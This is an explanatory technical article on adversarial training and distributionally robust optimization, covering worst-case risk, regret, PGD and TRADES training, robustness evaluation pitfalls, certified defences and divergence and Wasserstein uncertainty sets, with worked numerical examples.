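# Adversarial training and distributionally robust optimization: how close training comes to the worst case

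## What does it mean to train for the worst case?

Adversarial training and distributionally robust optimization (DRO) are two ways of fitting a machine-learning model to the hardest cases in a chosen collection. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the mean error over a set of training examples is low. Adversarial training first alters each example, within a fixed limit, to make the current model's error as large as possible, and then fits the model to the altered examples. DRO starts with a set of distributions that future data might come from and looks for the model that minimizes the largest expected error over that set. Engineers use these methods when they expect a model to meet data unlike its training data, or when someone may tamper with its inputs.

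### Average risk and worst-case risk

A *loss* is a number that measures how wrong a model is on one example. For a model $f$ that predicts a quantity $y$ from an input $x$, a common choice is the squared error. Writing $z$ for the pair $(x, y)$:

$$\ell(f, z) = (f(x) - y)^2$$

The *average risk* of a model is its expected loss on the distribution $P$ that the training data come from:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\,[\ell(f, z)]$$

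We can't observe $P$ directly, so in practice we train by lowering the average loss over the examples we have. We usually do this with gradient descent, which moves the parameters in small steps in the direction that lowers that average fastest.

An *uncertainty set* (some authors write "ambiguity set") is the collection of inputs, distributions or environments over which one takes the worst case. In adversarial training it might hold every image that differs from a given photograph by no more than a small amount per pixel. In DRO it often holds every distribution $Q$ within some distance $\rho$ of $P$, where $d$ is one of several measures of how far apart two distributions lie:

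$$\mathcal{U} = \{\,Q : d(Q, P) \le \rho\,\}$$

The *worst-case risk* is the largest expected loss over that set:

$$R_{\mathcal{U}}(f) = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} R_Q(f)$$

These definitions put the average and the worst case on one scale. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that if the set of distributions shrinks until it holds only the reference distribution, the problem becomes ordinary averaging. If the set instead contains every distribution over some range of outcomes, the worst case is the single outcome with the highest loss, because a distribution can put all its weight there. Most practical work on DRO uses sets between these extremes.

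### A small example

Suppose that 90% of the cases model A meets are easy, with a loss of 0.1 each, and 10% are hard, with a loss of 0.9 each. Its average loss is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, which is higher than the loss on easy cases and only a fifth of the loss on hard ones. We will compare model A with two other models.

| Model | Loss on easy cases | Loss on hard cases | Average | Worse group |
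|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

A and B have the same average risk, so ordinary training does not distinguish between them. It ranks A above C, although C cuts the hard group's loss from 0.9 to 0.2. The easy group has nine times the weight in the average, so reducing its loss by 0.01 lowers the average even if the hard group's loss rises by almost 0.09.

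Whether C beats A under a worst-case rule depends on the uncertainty set. If the share of hard cases is $q$, the expected loss of A is 0.1 + 0.8$q$. Someone who thinks the share might rise to 30% gets a worst-case risk of 0.34 for A and should choose C, while someone who is sure it will never exceed 12% gets 0.196 and should keep A.

Duchi and Namkoong, in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018), observe that models often achieve high average performance by sacrificing performance on minority subpopulations. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) reports the same problem with standard training, but adds that guarding against the worst of all subpopulations may be too conservative when only some features of the data are likely to shift.

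### Regret

A high loss can mean that the model is poor, or that every model would do poorly in that situation. *Regret* separates the two. It is the gap between a model's risk and the lowest risk that any available model reaches on the same distribution:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_P(f) = R_P(f) - \inf_{f'} R_P(f')$$

An agent's regret is how much worse it does than the best possible policy (a rule for choosing actions) in the same environment or on the same goal. *Minimax regret* means choosing the model or policy whose largest regret over the uncertainty set is smallest.

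This rule and the rule of smallest worst-case risk can disagree even in tiny problems. In an example from *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022), the task is to guess the mean of a quantity under squared loss, and the only allowed guesses are 0.3 and 0.6. Under the first distribution, the quantity is always 0.1. Under the second, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the mean is 0.5 and even the best possible guess, 0.5, would have an expected loss of 0.25.

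| Guess | Risk, first distribution | Risk, second distribution | Largest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

A guess of 0.6 is better by worst-case risk, and 0.3 is better by minimax regret. The guess of 0.3 is within 0.2 of the true mean under both distributions, while 0.6 misses the first mean by 0.5. But the second distribution is so noisy that both guesses have their largest risk under it, so comparing their worst-case risks ignores the first distribution.

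Minimax regret also has awkward cases. In another example from Agarwal and Zhang, one model has risks of 0.5 and 0.9 on two distributions, and a second model has risks of very slightly more than 0.5 and 0.4. A third model has zero risk on the first distribution but does terribly on the second, so the largest regret is 0.5 for the first model and very slightly more for the second. Minimax regret therefore selects the first model, even though its largest regret is only negligibly smaller and its risk on the second distribution is more than twice as high. Worst-case risk selects the second model, which Agarwal and Zhang think is arguably right. Manski (2020), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, takes the general view that there is no clearly best way to choose among the options that remain after removing any option for which another never does worse and sometimes does better.

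When losses cannot be negative, regret never exceeds risk, so a model with a worst-case risk near zero also has a worst-case regret near zero. The disagreement between risk and regret therefore matters mainly when some of the loss is unavoidable. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) studies linear regression with several outputs, where the data may shift by a limited amount between training and use. As the permitted shift shrinks towards zero, DRO, minimax regret and plain least squares all come within a constant factor of the lowest regret that any method can guarantee. For a shift of fixed size, plain least squares can have unbounded regret, and DRO's regret can exceed the optimum by a factor that grows with the number of inputs and outputs. With only a few outputs, DRO still attains the best possible rate.

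### Where the idea came from

The worst-case rule in statistics goes back to Abraham Wald. According to *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011), Wald proposed in 1939 that a statistician who has no prior probabilities for the states of the world should choose the procedure whose maximum risk is smallest. He later recast the problem as a game against Nature, though he granted that Nature can hardly be said to want the statistician to lose. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) proved that such minimax solutions exist under fairly weak conditions. The statistician Leonard Savage objected in 1951 that the rule is far too pessimistic when applied to plain losses, because in some problems it would have a statistician act as if in complete ignorance, however much data came in. Savage instead used regret, the difference between each loss and the best result available in the same state.

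Kuhn and colleagues trace DRO to operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, where Herbert Scarf studied in 1958 how much stock to order when one knows only the mean and variance of demand. In 1973 Allen Soyster dropped probabilities and asked for the decision that does best against the worst value in a set. This approach, robust optimization, received little attention until the late 1990s, when Aharon Ben-Tal, Arkadi Nemirovski, Laurent El Ghaoui and others developed it into a full theory. Its strict form was often too cautious to use. For example, *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015) notes that a timetable that must hold up under every delay in the set may need too much buffer time to be practical.

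The worst case became a concern for neural networks in 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give a chosen wrong label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reports that people can hardly see these changes, and calls the altered images adversarial examples. On pictures of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought the attacked network's accuracy down to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, more than fifteen times as large, made the digits hardly readable but still left an accuracy of 51%. A test with random noise measures an average over disturbances, so it would have given almost no warning. The attack needs no exotic tools because, as the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains, the calculation that shows how to adjust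 a network's parameters to lower the loss also shows how to adjust the pixels to raise it.

### Why the question matters for theories of agents

A *necessity theorem* shows that any agent that performs well enough on a stated class of tasks or shifts must contain a certain structure, such as a *world model* (an approximation of the environment's causal structure or of how it responds to actions). Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) derives an approximate causal model from a bound on regret over a large set of distribution shifts. The bound has to hold for every shift in the set, but gradient descent on a training set delivers good performance only on average. If regret runs from 0 to 1, an agent with an average regret of 0.01 over 1,000 tasks may fail completely on ten of them. Adversarial training and DRO are the main practical attempts to narrow the gap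 between average and worst-case performance, so they are the natural place to look for evidence on whether real training can make the premise of such a theorem true.

Some necessity theorems don't require good performance in the worst case. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) recovers an approximate model of the environment from an agent's low average regret over a specified family of diagnostic goals, each of which tests how often an action leads to a given result. The theorem bounds the model's average error. Low average regret on other training tasks would meet the theorem's premise only if good performance carried over to the diagnostic goals.

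The result of worst-case training depends on which set one chooses and how well one finds the maximum over it. A guarantee over a narrow set doesn't cover cases just outside it, while a very wide set can force a model to give up accuracy on likely cases to handle absurd ones. Computational difficulty also affects the choice, since some sets make the resulting problem much harder to solve than others (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, 2010). Finding the maximum takes a single comparison in the example of the easy and hard groups, but a picture of 784 pixels, each of which may go up or down by one fixed step, has 2^784 altered versions, or about 10^236. Training can check only some of these, and the loss on the worst version it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum, so a low loss under attack may mean either that the model is robust or that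 the search was poor.

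## How does adversarial training work?

Adversarial training puts a search for damaging inputs inside the ordinary training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\,\ell(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\delta$ for the change to the input, and $S$ for the set of changes the adversary may make. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. If the expression is close to zero, few examples have an allowed change that causes a large loss.

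The maximum sits inside the expectation, so the objective takes the worst case over changes to each input but still averages over inputs. A model can do well on it and yet fail on a small group of examples. (The problem is also a special case of DRO, in which the adversary may move every data point by a limited distance.)

### The limits on the adversary

The set $S$ usually holds every change up to a certain size, and the two common measures of size are the L-infinity and L2 norms:

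$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \varepsilon$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. An L-infinity adversary may change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$. An L2 adversary may make a change whose total length is at most $\varepsilon$, either concentrated in a few pixels or spread across many. The two limits are on very different scales. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers, so an L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows changes with an L2 length of up to 1.74.

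### A linear example

Take a classifier with weights $w = (2, -1)$ that predicts +1 when $w \cdot x$ is positive, and an input $x = (0.5, 0.2)$ whose true label is +1. The margin, $y\,(w \cdot x)$, is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. An adversary who may change each coordinate by 0.1 should lower the first, which has a positive weight, and raise the second, which has a negative one. The altered input is (0.4, 0.3), and its margin is 0.5. In general, the worst change costs the limit times the sum of the absolute weights:

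$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) \;=\; y\,(w\cdot x) - \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1 \;=\; 0.8 - 0.1\times 3$$

With an L2 limit of 0.1, the cost is 0.1 times the Euclidean length of the weights, and the margin only falls to 0.58.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this formula to argue that even a linear model can have adversarial examples. The worst-case change in the score grows with the number of inputs, even when the limit on each input stays the same. If a linear model takes 784 pixels, each with a weight of size 0.1, and each pixel can change by at most 0.1, the worst change moves the score by 7.84. Moving each pixel up or down by 0.1 at random typically moves the score by about 0.28.

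After the attack, adversarial training updates the weights using the altered input. In the two-coordinate example, the attack raises the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, from 0.37 to 0.47. One gradient step of size 1 on the altered input changes the weights to about (2.15, −0.89) and raises the worst-case margin from 0.5 to 0.594. The same step on the original input gives weights of about (2.16, −0.94) and a worst-case margin of 0.581. The difference is small, but training repeats the step many thousands of times.

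For this linear model, adversarial training is the same as subtracting $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ from every margin. This resembles adding a penalty on large weights to the loss, as is common, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the adversarial penalty fades once the model classifies an example by a large margin.

### From one gradient step to many

No such formula exists for a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues' *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) treats the loss as if it were linear around the input and takes one step to the edge of the allowed set:

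$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one gradient calculation, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had used an optimizer too slow for routine training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, giving equal weight to the loss on clean and altered images. It misclassified 17.9% of images altered by FGSM, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network without adversarial training. Two control networks trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, so the direction of the changes mattered.

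But the test used the same attack as the training. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and got 95.1% accuracy on images altered by FGSM, higher than its 90.3% on clean images. Its accuracy against an attack with several steps was 0.0%, because it had overfitted to the restricted set of changes that FGSM produces.

Their own method uses *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

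$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves the point back to the nearest allowed input if the step has left the set. Under an L-infinity limit, this means clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. (Despite its name, PGD climbs the loss here.) One training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples and move each to a random point within its limit.
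2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, take a step of size $\alpha$, and project. Repeat this a fixed number of times.
3. Treat the altered images as ordinary data, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights.

Each weight update changes the model slightly, so the attack has to start again for the next batch. With seven attack steps, each update needs eight gradient calculations, while ordinary training needs one.

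Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, with a limit of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of 2 with a limit of 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. Their accuracy figures from 2017 are now mainly of historical interest:

| Test images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
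| PGD, strongest version tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |

With ordinary training, a CIFAR-10 network of the same design had 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images but only 3.5% under the strongest attack, so adversarial training greatly improved accuracy under attack. Network size also mattered, since very small networks trained against PGD ended up predicting the same class for every image. Accuracy in the table also falls with each increase in search effort, so the true minimum may be lower than the last row.

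Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does. They acknowledged that the experiment couldn't rule out isolated points with much higher loss.

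### Danskin's theorem and the weight update

The third step of the procedure treats the altered image as fixed, although the worst change depends on the weights. The usual justification is a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s. Write the worst-case loss on one example as $\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in S}\ell(\theta,x+\delta,y)$. If the loss is smooth in the weights, $S$ is closed and bounded, and exactly one change $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

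$$\nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

A small change in the weights may also shift the worst perturbation, $\delta^*$. But $\delta^*$ maximizes the loss, so this shift has no first-order effect on the loss and we can ignore it.

The theorem assumes the true maximum, but PGD finds only an approximate one. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply, and points to the method's good results in practice. An update computed at a point other than the true maximum lowers the loss there but may leave the worst-case loss unchanged, or raise it. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a case in which a poorly chosen inner point gives a gradient of zero, and training stops. Mądry and colleagues partly addressed this problem by arguing that a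 local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region, so the update at least makes progress against an adversary confined to that region.

Even when the attack finds a true maximum, the training step can fail to lower the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues had derived a corollary that a step against any nonzero gradient at a maximizer lowers this loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that the corollary is false. Volkan Cevher, a co-author, gives a small counterexample in the slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let the loss be $\theta\delta$, with $\delta$ between −1 and 1, and start at $\theta = 0$. Every $\delta$ is then a maximizer, because the loss is always zero. Choosing $\delta = 1$ gives a gradient of 1, so the update makes $\theta$ negative. The worst-case loss is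 $|\theta|$, so moving $\theta$ in either direction from zero raises it.

Ties like this may be common in practice. Cevher shows that attacks on the same image from different starting points produce clearly different changes to it, with similar losses. Latorre and colleagues built a training method on the correct reading of the theorem, and on CIFAR-10 it gained robustness faster early in training. But standard PGD training did better on networks with the usual components, a result they say current theory cannot explain.

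Alternating between attack and update may also never converge. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that this can happen even for a linear classifier in a simple model where a robust solution exists. The case for adversarial training therefore rests mostly on experiments, so the quality of the tests is important.

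### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, changed the objective. They split a classifier's error under attack into two parts: its error on clean inputs, and the share of inputs that it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed change to flip the answer. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each part:

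$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \beta\,\max_{\delta\in S} D\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The ordinary loss rewards correct answers on unaltered inputs. The penalty $D$ measures how far the predicted class probabilities move under the worst change, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The penalty doesn't involve the label, so training can also use unlabelled images.

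The inner search again uses PGD, but TRADES starts it from the original image with a little random noise added. At the original image itself, the two predictions are identical, so $D$ and its gradient are both zero and PGD would never move.

On CIFAR-10, increasing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 raised a smaller network's robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% but lowered its clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. A larger TRADES network with $\beta = 6$ reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% accuracy under a 20-step attack. Mądry and colleagues' network reached 47.0% in the same test. The TRADES network misclassified 15.1% of clean images, and the attack caused it to misclassify another 28.3%.

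### Why surviving an attack proves little

An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. One successful change is enough to show that a model isn't robust on an input, so proving robustness requires ruling out every allowed change.

The best-known cause of misleading results is *gradient masking*, where a model still has adversarial examples but its gradients don't help the attack find them. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the image. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow, though a slightly larger change could still move many pixels to another level.

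In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found ways around masked gradients. For a step like rounding, they ran the real computation forwards but computed gradients as if the step left its input unchanged. For defences that use randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training withstood the attacks, keeping 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

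With full access to the model, a multi-step attack should beat a one-step attack, and an attack that uses gradients should beat one that doesn't. If either order is reversed, the gradient search is probably stuck. An attack that can change the image without limit should always succeed, since it can replace the image entirely, so failure there is also a warning sign.

Despite these lessons, thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020 all failed against similar methods in a later evaluation, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026).

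Attacks can also fail because they maximize the wrong quantity. Most use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class. Suppose the model gives one altered image a probability of 0.34 for the correct class and 0.33 for each of two others. It still classifies the image correctly, with a cross-entropy of 1.08. If it gives another altered image 0.45 for the correct class and 0.55 for a wrong one, it makes an error, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. A search for the highest cross-entropy would therefore select the first image, which doesn't fool the model. Cevher recommends maximizing a wrong class's score minus the correct class's score.

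Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, which became the standard test. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so poor tuning can't weaken the test. Two are versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss based on differences between class scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the model's answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a synthesis of research on evaluation, notes that when Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than earlier tests for all but one, often by over ten percentage points.

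Even well-established methods can mask gradients by accident. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. Two runs differed only in their random seed:

| Run | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
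| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

Someone who compared the two networks by clean accuracy and PGD would pick the unstable one, which is about half as robust under the better test. The problem appeared in seven of ten runs with these settings and in all ten with $\beta = 1$. A larger batch size or a higher $\beta$ removed it.

AutoAttack also has limits. Talluri describes a newer attack that outperformed it on 16 of 20 defended models. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, lists the best known attack result beside the AutoAttack figure.

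Talluri also covers 2025 work on diffusion purification, a defence that uses an image-generating model to clean an input before classifying it. Its apparent robustness collapsed once attackers computed the gradients correctly and tested enough random draws. Earlier evaluations of the defence had made much the same mistake that Athalye and colleagues described in 2018.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, object that every such figure depends on the attack, the norm and the settings, and they treat neither PGD nor AutoAttack as ground truth. Running AutoAttack on 1,000 images for one large model took them 5.4 hours on a modern processor. Their alternative scores how well the pattern of a model's gradients matches the structure of the image, without generating any attacks. It agrees with attack-based rankings on about 84% of pairs of models. That may be good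 enough for quick screening, but the score doesn't bound the loss, and the evidence for it so far is that it agrees with rankings they distrust.

### Certified robustness

*Certified* methods compute an upper bound on the loss over all allowed changes, or prove that no allowed change can alter the predicted class. A model's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. A theorem that assumes good performance over a whole set needs a certified guarantee.

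*Randomized smoothing* replaces a classifier with a vote. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each one, and returns the most common answer. A small shift of the input can change the probability of any outcome under the noise only by a limited amount, so a clear winner must stay the winner nearby. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible version. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the top class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, then no change with an L2 length below

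$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.64. In practice one has to estimate the probabilities from samples, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty, and each prediction requires many runs of the network.

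On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy for L2 changes shorter than 0.5. The guarantee covers only small changes. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length 0.5 moves each value by about a third of one brightness level out of 255. Gaussian smoothing also certifies only round L2 regions. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes how this limit has led researchers to try other noise distributions.

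*Bound propagation* starts with the range each input can take and calculates, layer by layer through the network, the range each later value can take. In the linear example, the inputs lie in [0.4, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.3], so the score $2x_1 - x_2$ lies in [0.5, 1.1] and the prediction is safe.

With more layers, the simplest version doesn't account for how values depend on each other. If two hidden units both equal $x_1$, their difference is always zero, but subtracting their ranges gives [−0.2, 0.2]. Such errors can add up until the bound is too loose to certify a robust network. Training a network to have tight bounds helps, but it reduces accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, a provable defence from 2018 that used a more refined relaxation of the network had an accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 27.1% on clean images and 23.5% under PGD.

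The gap between those two figures is small, as one hopes with certification, but the classifier was wrong on most clean images. Certificates also depend on correct software. Talluri reports that a recent benchmark, SoundnessBench, exposed bugs in three established neural network verifiers.

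## How does distributionally robust optimization work?

Distributionally robust optimization chooses the model with the smallest worst-case risk:

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}[\ell(\theta,z)]$$

The unknown in the inner problem is a probability distribution, so the search may have infinitely many dimensions. Whether anyone can solve it depends on the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$. Early sets, such as Scarf's, contained every distribution with a given mean and variance. Kuhn and colleagues point out that strikingly different distributions can share these values, so such sets always include implausible ones. Machine-learning researchers now mostly use divergence balls, which limit how much an adversary may reweight the data, Wasserstein balls, which limit how far the adversary may move it, or mixtures of known groups. (Some sets instead contain the distributions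 that interventions on a causal system would produce.)

### Reweighting the data: divergence balls

Suppose that a distribution $Q$ makes each case $w(z)$ times as likely as it is under the reference distribution $P$. The weights average 1 under $P$, and a *divergence* measures how far they stray from 1. Two common choices are the chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences:

$$\chi^2(Q,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[(w-1)^2\big]\qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q,P)=\mathbb{E}_P[w\log w]$$

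Take model A from the first section, which has a loss of 0.1 on the easy 90% of cases and 0.9 on the hard 10%. With a chi-squared radius of 0.25, the adversary can raise the share of hard cases to 25%. Hard cases then have a weight of 2.5 and easy ones a weight of 0.75/0.9, or about 0.833, which uses up the whole budget:

$$0.1\times(1.5)^2+0.9\times(-0.167)^2=0.225+0.025=0.25$$

The expected loss rises from 0.18 to 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. Model C has a loss of 0.2 on every case, so DRO with this radius selects it over A. The choice switches from A to C at a radius of only about 0.007, which lets the share of hard cases reach 12.5%.

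One can get the same answer from the variance of the loss, which for model A is 0.1 × 0.72² + 0.9 × 0.08² = 0.0576. The mean plus the square root of the radius times the variance is 0.18 + √(0.25 × 0.0576) = 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30. In general,

$$\sup_{\chi^2(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}$$

as long as the radius is not too large. To see why, note that reweighting changes the expected loss by the average of $(w-1)(\ell-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell])$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the square root in the formula. It reaches that value when the weights rise in a straight line with the loss:

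$$w=1+\sqrt{\rho/\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}\;\big(\ell-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\big)$$

Weights can't be negative, so the formula holds only until the weight of the easiest cases reaches zero. For model A this happens at a radius of 9, when hard cases make up all the data and the expected loss is 0.9. At larger radii the true worst case stays at 0.9, but the formula keeps rising and gives 1.14 at a radius of 16, which is more than the loss on any case.

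Duchi and Namkoong derived this formula for finite samples in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016), while looking for a practical way to penalize variance. Adding the penalty directly usually gives a non-convex problem, which may have several local minima, even when the loss is convex. The DRO objective is a maximum over weighted averages of the loss, so it stays convex whenever the loss is. Their definition of the divergence includes a factor of ½, so the radius of 0.25 here is 0.125 in their paper.

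In a KL ball, the worst-case weights rise exponentially with the loss instead of linearly. This makes no difference in the example because the loss has only two values. A KL radius of about 0.092 again allows 25% hard cases. When losses vary more widely, the KL weights concentrate more on the largest ones.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. It equals the highest average loss over all reweightings in which no weight exceeds $1/\alpha$. The worst 40% of model A's cases consist of all the hard ones and a third of the easy ones, so the CVaR is (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1)/0.4 = 0.30. The weights are capped at 1/0.4 = 2.5, the weight that hard cases had in the chi-squared example.

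Each of these worst cases depends on the whole data set, which makes training on small batches difficult. A batch of ten random cases contains no hard ones about 35% of the time, and no reweighting of such a batch can raise model A's loss above 0.1. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) shows that the variance of the batch gradient falls in inverse proportion to the batch size for CVaR, and for a version of chi-squared DRO that penalizes divergence instead of capping it. This guarantee does not extend to a fixed chi-squared radius, because for every batch size there are problems where the variance stays above a level proportional to the radius.

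KL, chi-squared and CVaR sets contain only distributions that reweight cases already possible under $P$. If $P$ comes from a training set with no photographs of snow, every distribution in these sets gives such photographs zero probability. Total variation balls, which limit how much probability may change, can include new cases, but Kuhn and colleagues note that most work on them excludes such cases.

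### Moving the data: Wasserstein balls

A *Wasserstein distance* measures the work needed to turn one distribution into another. If we picture the two distributions as piles of sand, it is the lowest total cost of reshaping one pile into the other. Let $c(z,z')$ be the cost of moving a unit of probability from $z'$ to $z$. Then

$$W_c(Q,P)=\inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}[c(z,z')]$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all plans for moving $P$ into the shape of $Q$. If the cost is the distance moved, then moving every point by 0.1 costs as much as moving a tenth of the points by 1. With squared distance, the second plan costs ten times as much as the first. In either case, the points may land on inputs that never occur in the training data.

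The worst case over a Wasserstein ball seems to require a search over all such rearrangements. A duality theorem, which Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with I.I.D. Structure*, state in a general form, reduces it to a search over a single number $\gamma$:

$$\sup_{W_c(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{z_0\sim P}\Big[\sup_z\big(\ell(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big)\Big]\Big\}$$

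The formula replaces the adversary's fixed transport budget with a penalty of $\gamma$ per unit of transport. The adversary can then treat each data point separately, moving it to wherever the loss minus the penalty is highest. The formula uses the $\gamma$ that gives the lowest total, and in simple cases the adversary's best moves at that $\gamma$ use exactly the budget $\rho$.

For example, let the loss be $2z$, the transport cost be the squared distance, and the budget be $\rho = 0.01$. At $\gamma = 10$, the adversary moves every point up by 0.1, which has a transport cost of 0.01 per point and raises the expected loss by 0.2. In the dual formula, the inner supremum adds 0.1 to the expected loss and $\gamma\rho$ adds the other 0.1. Any other $\gamma$ gives a higher total.

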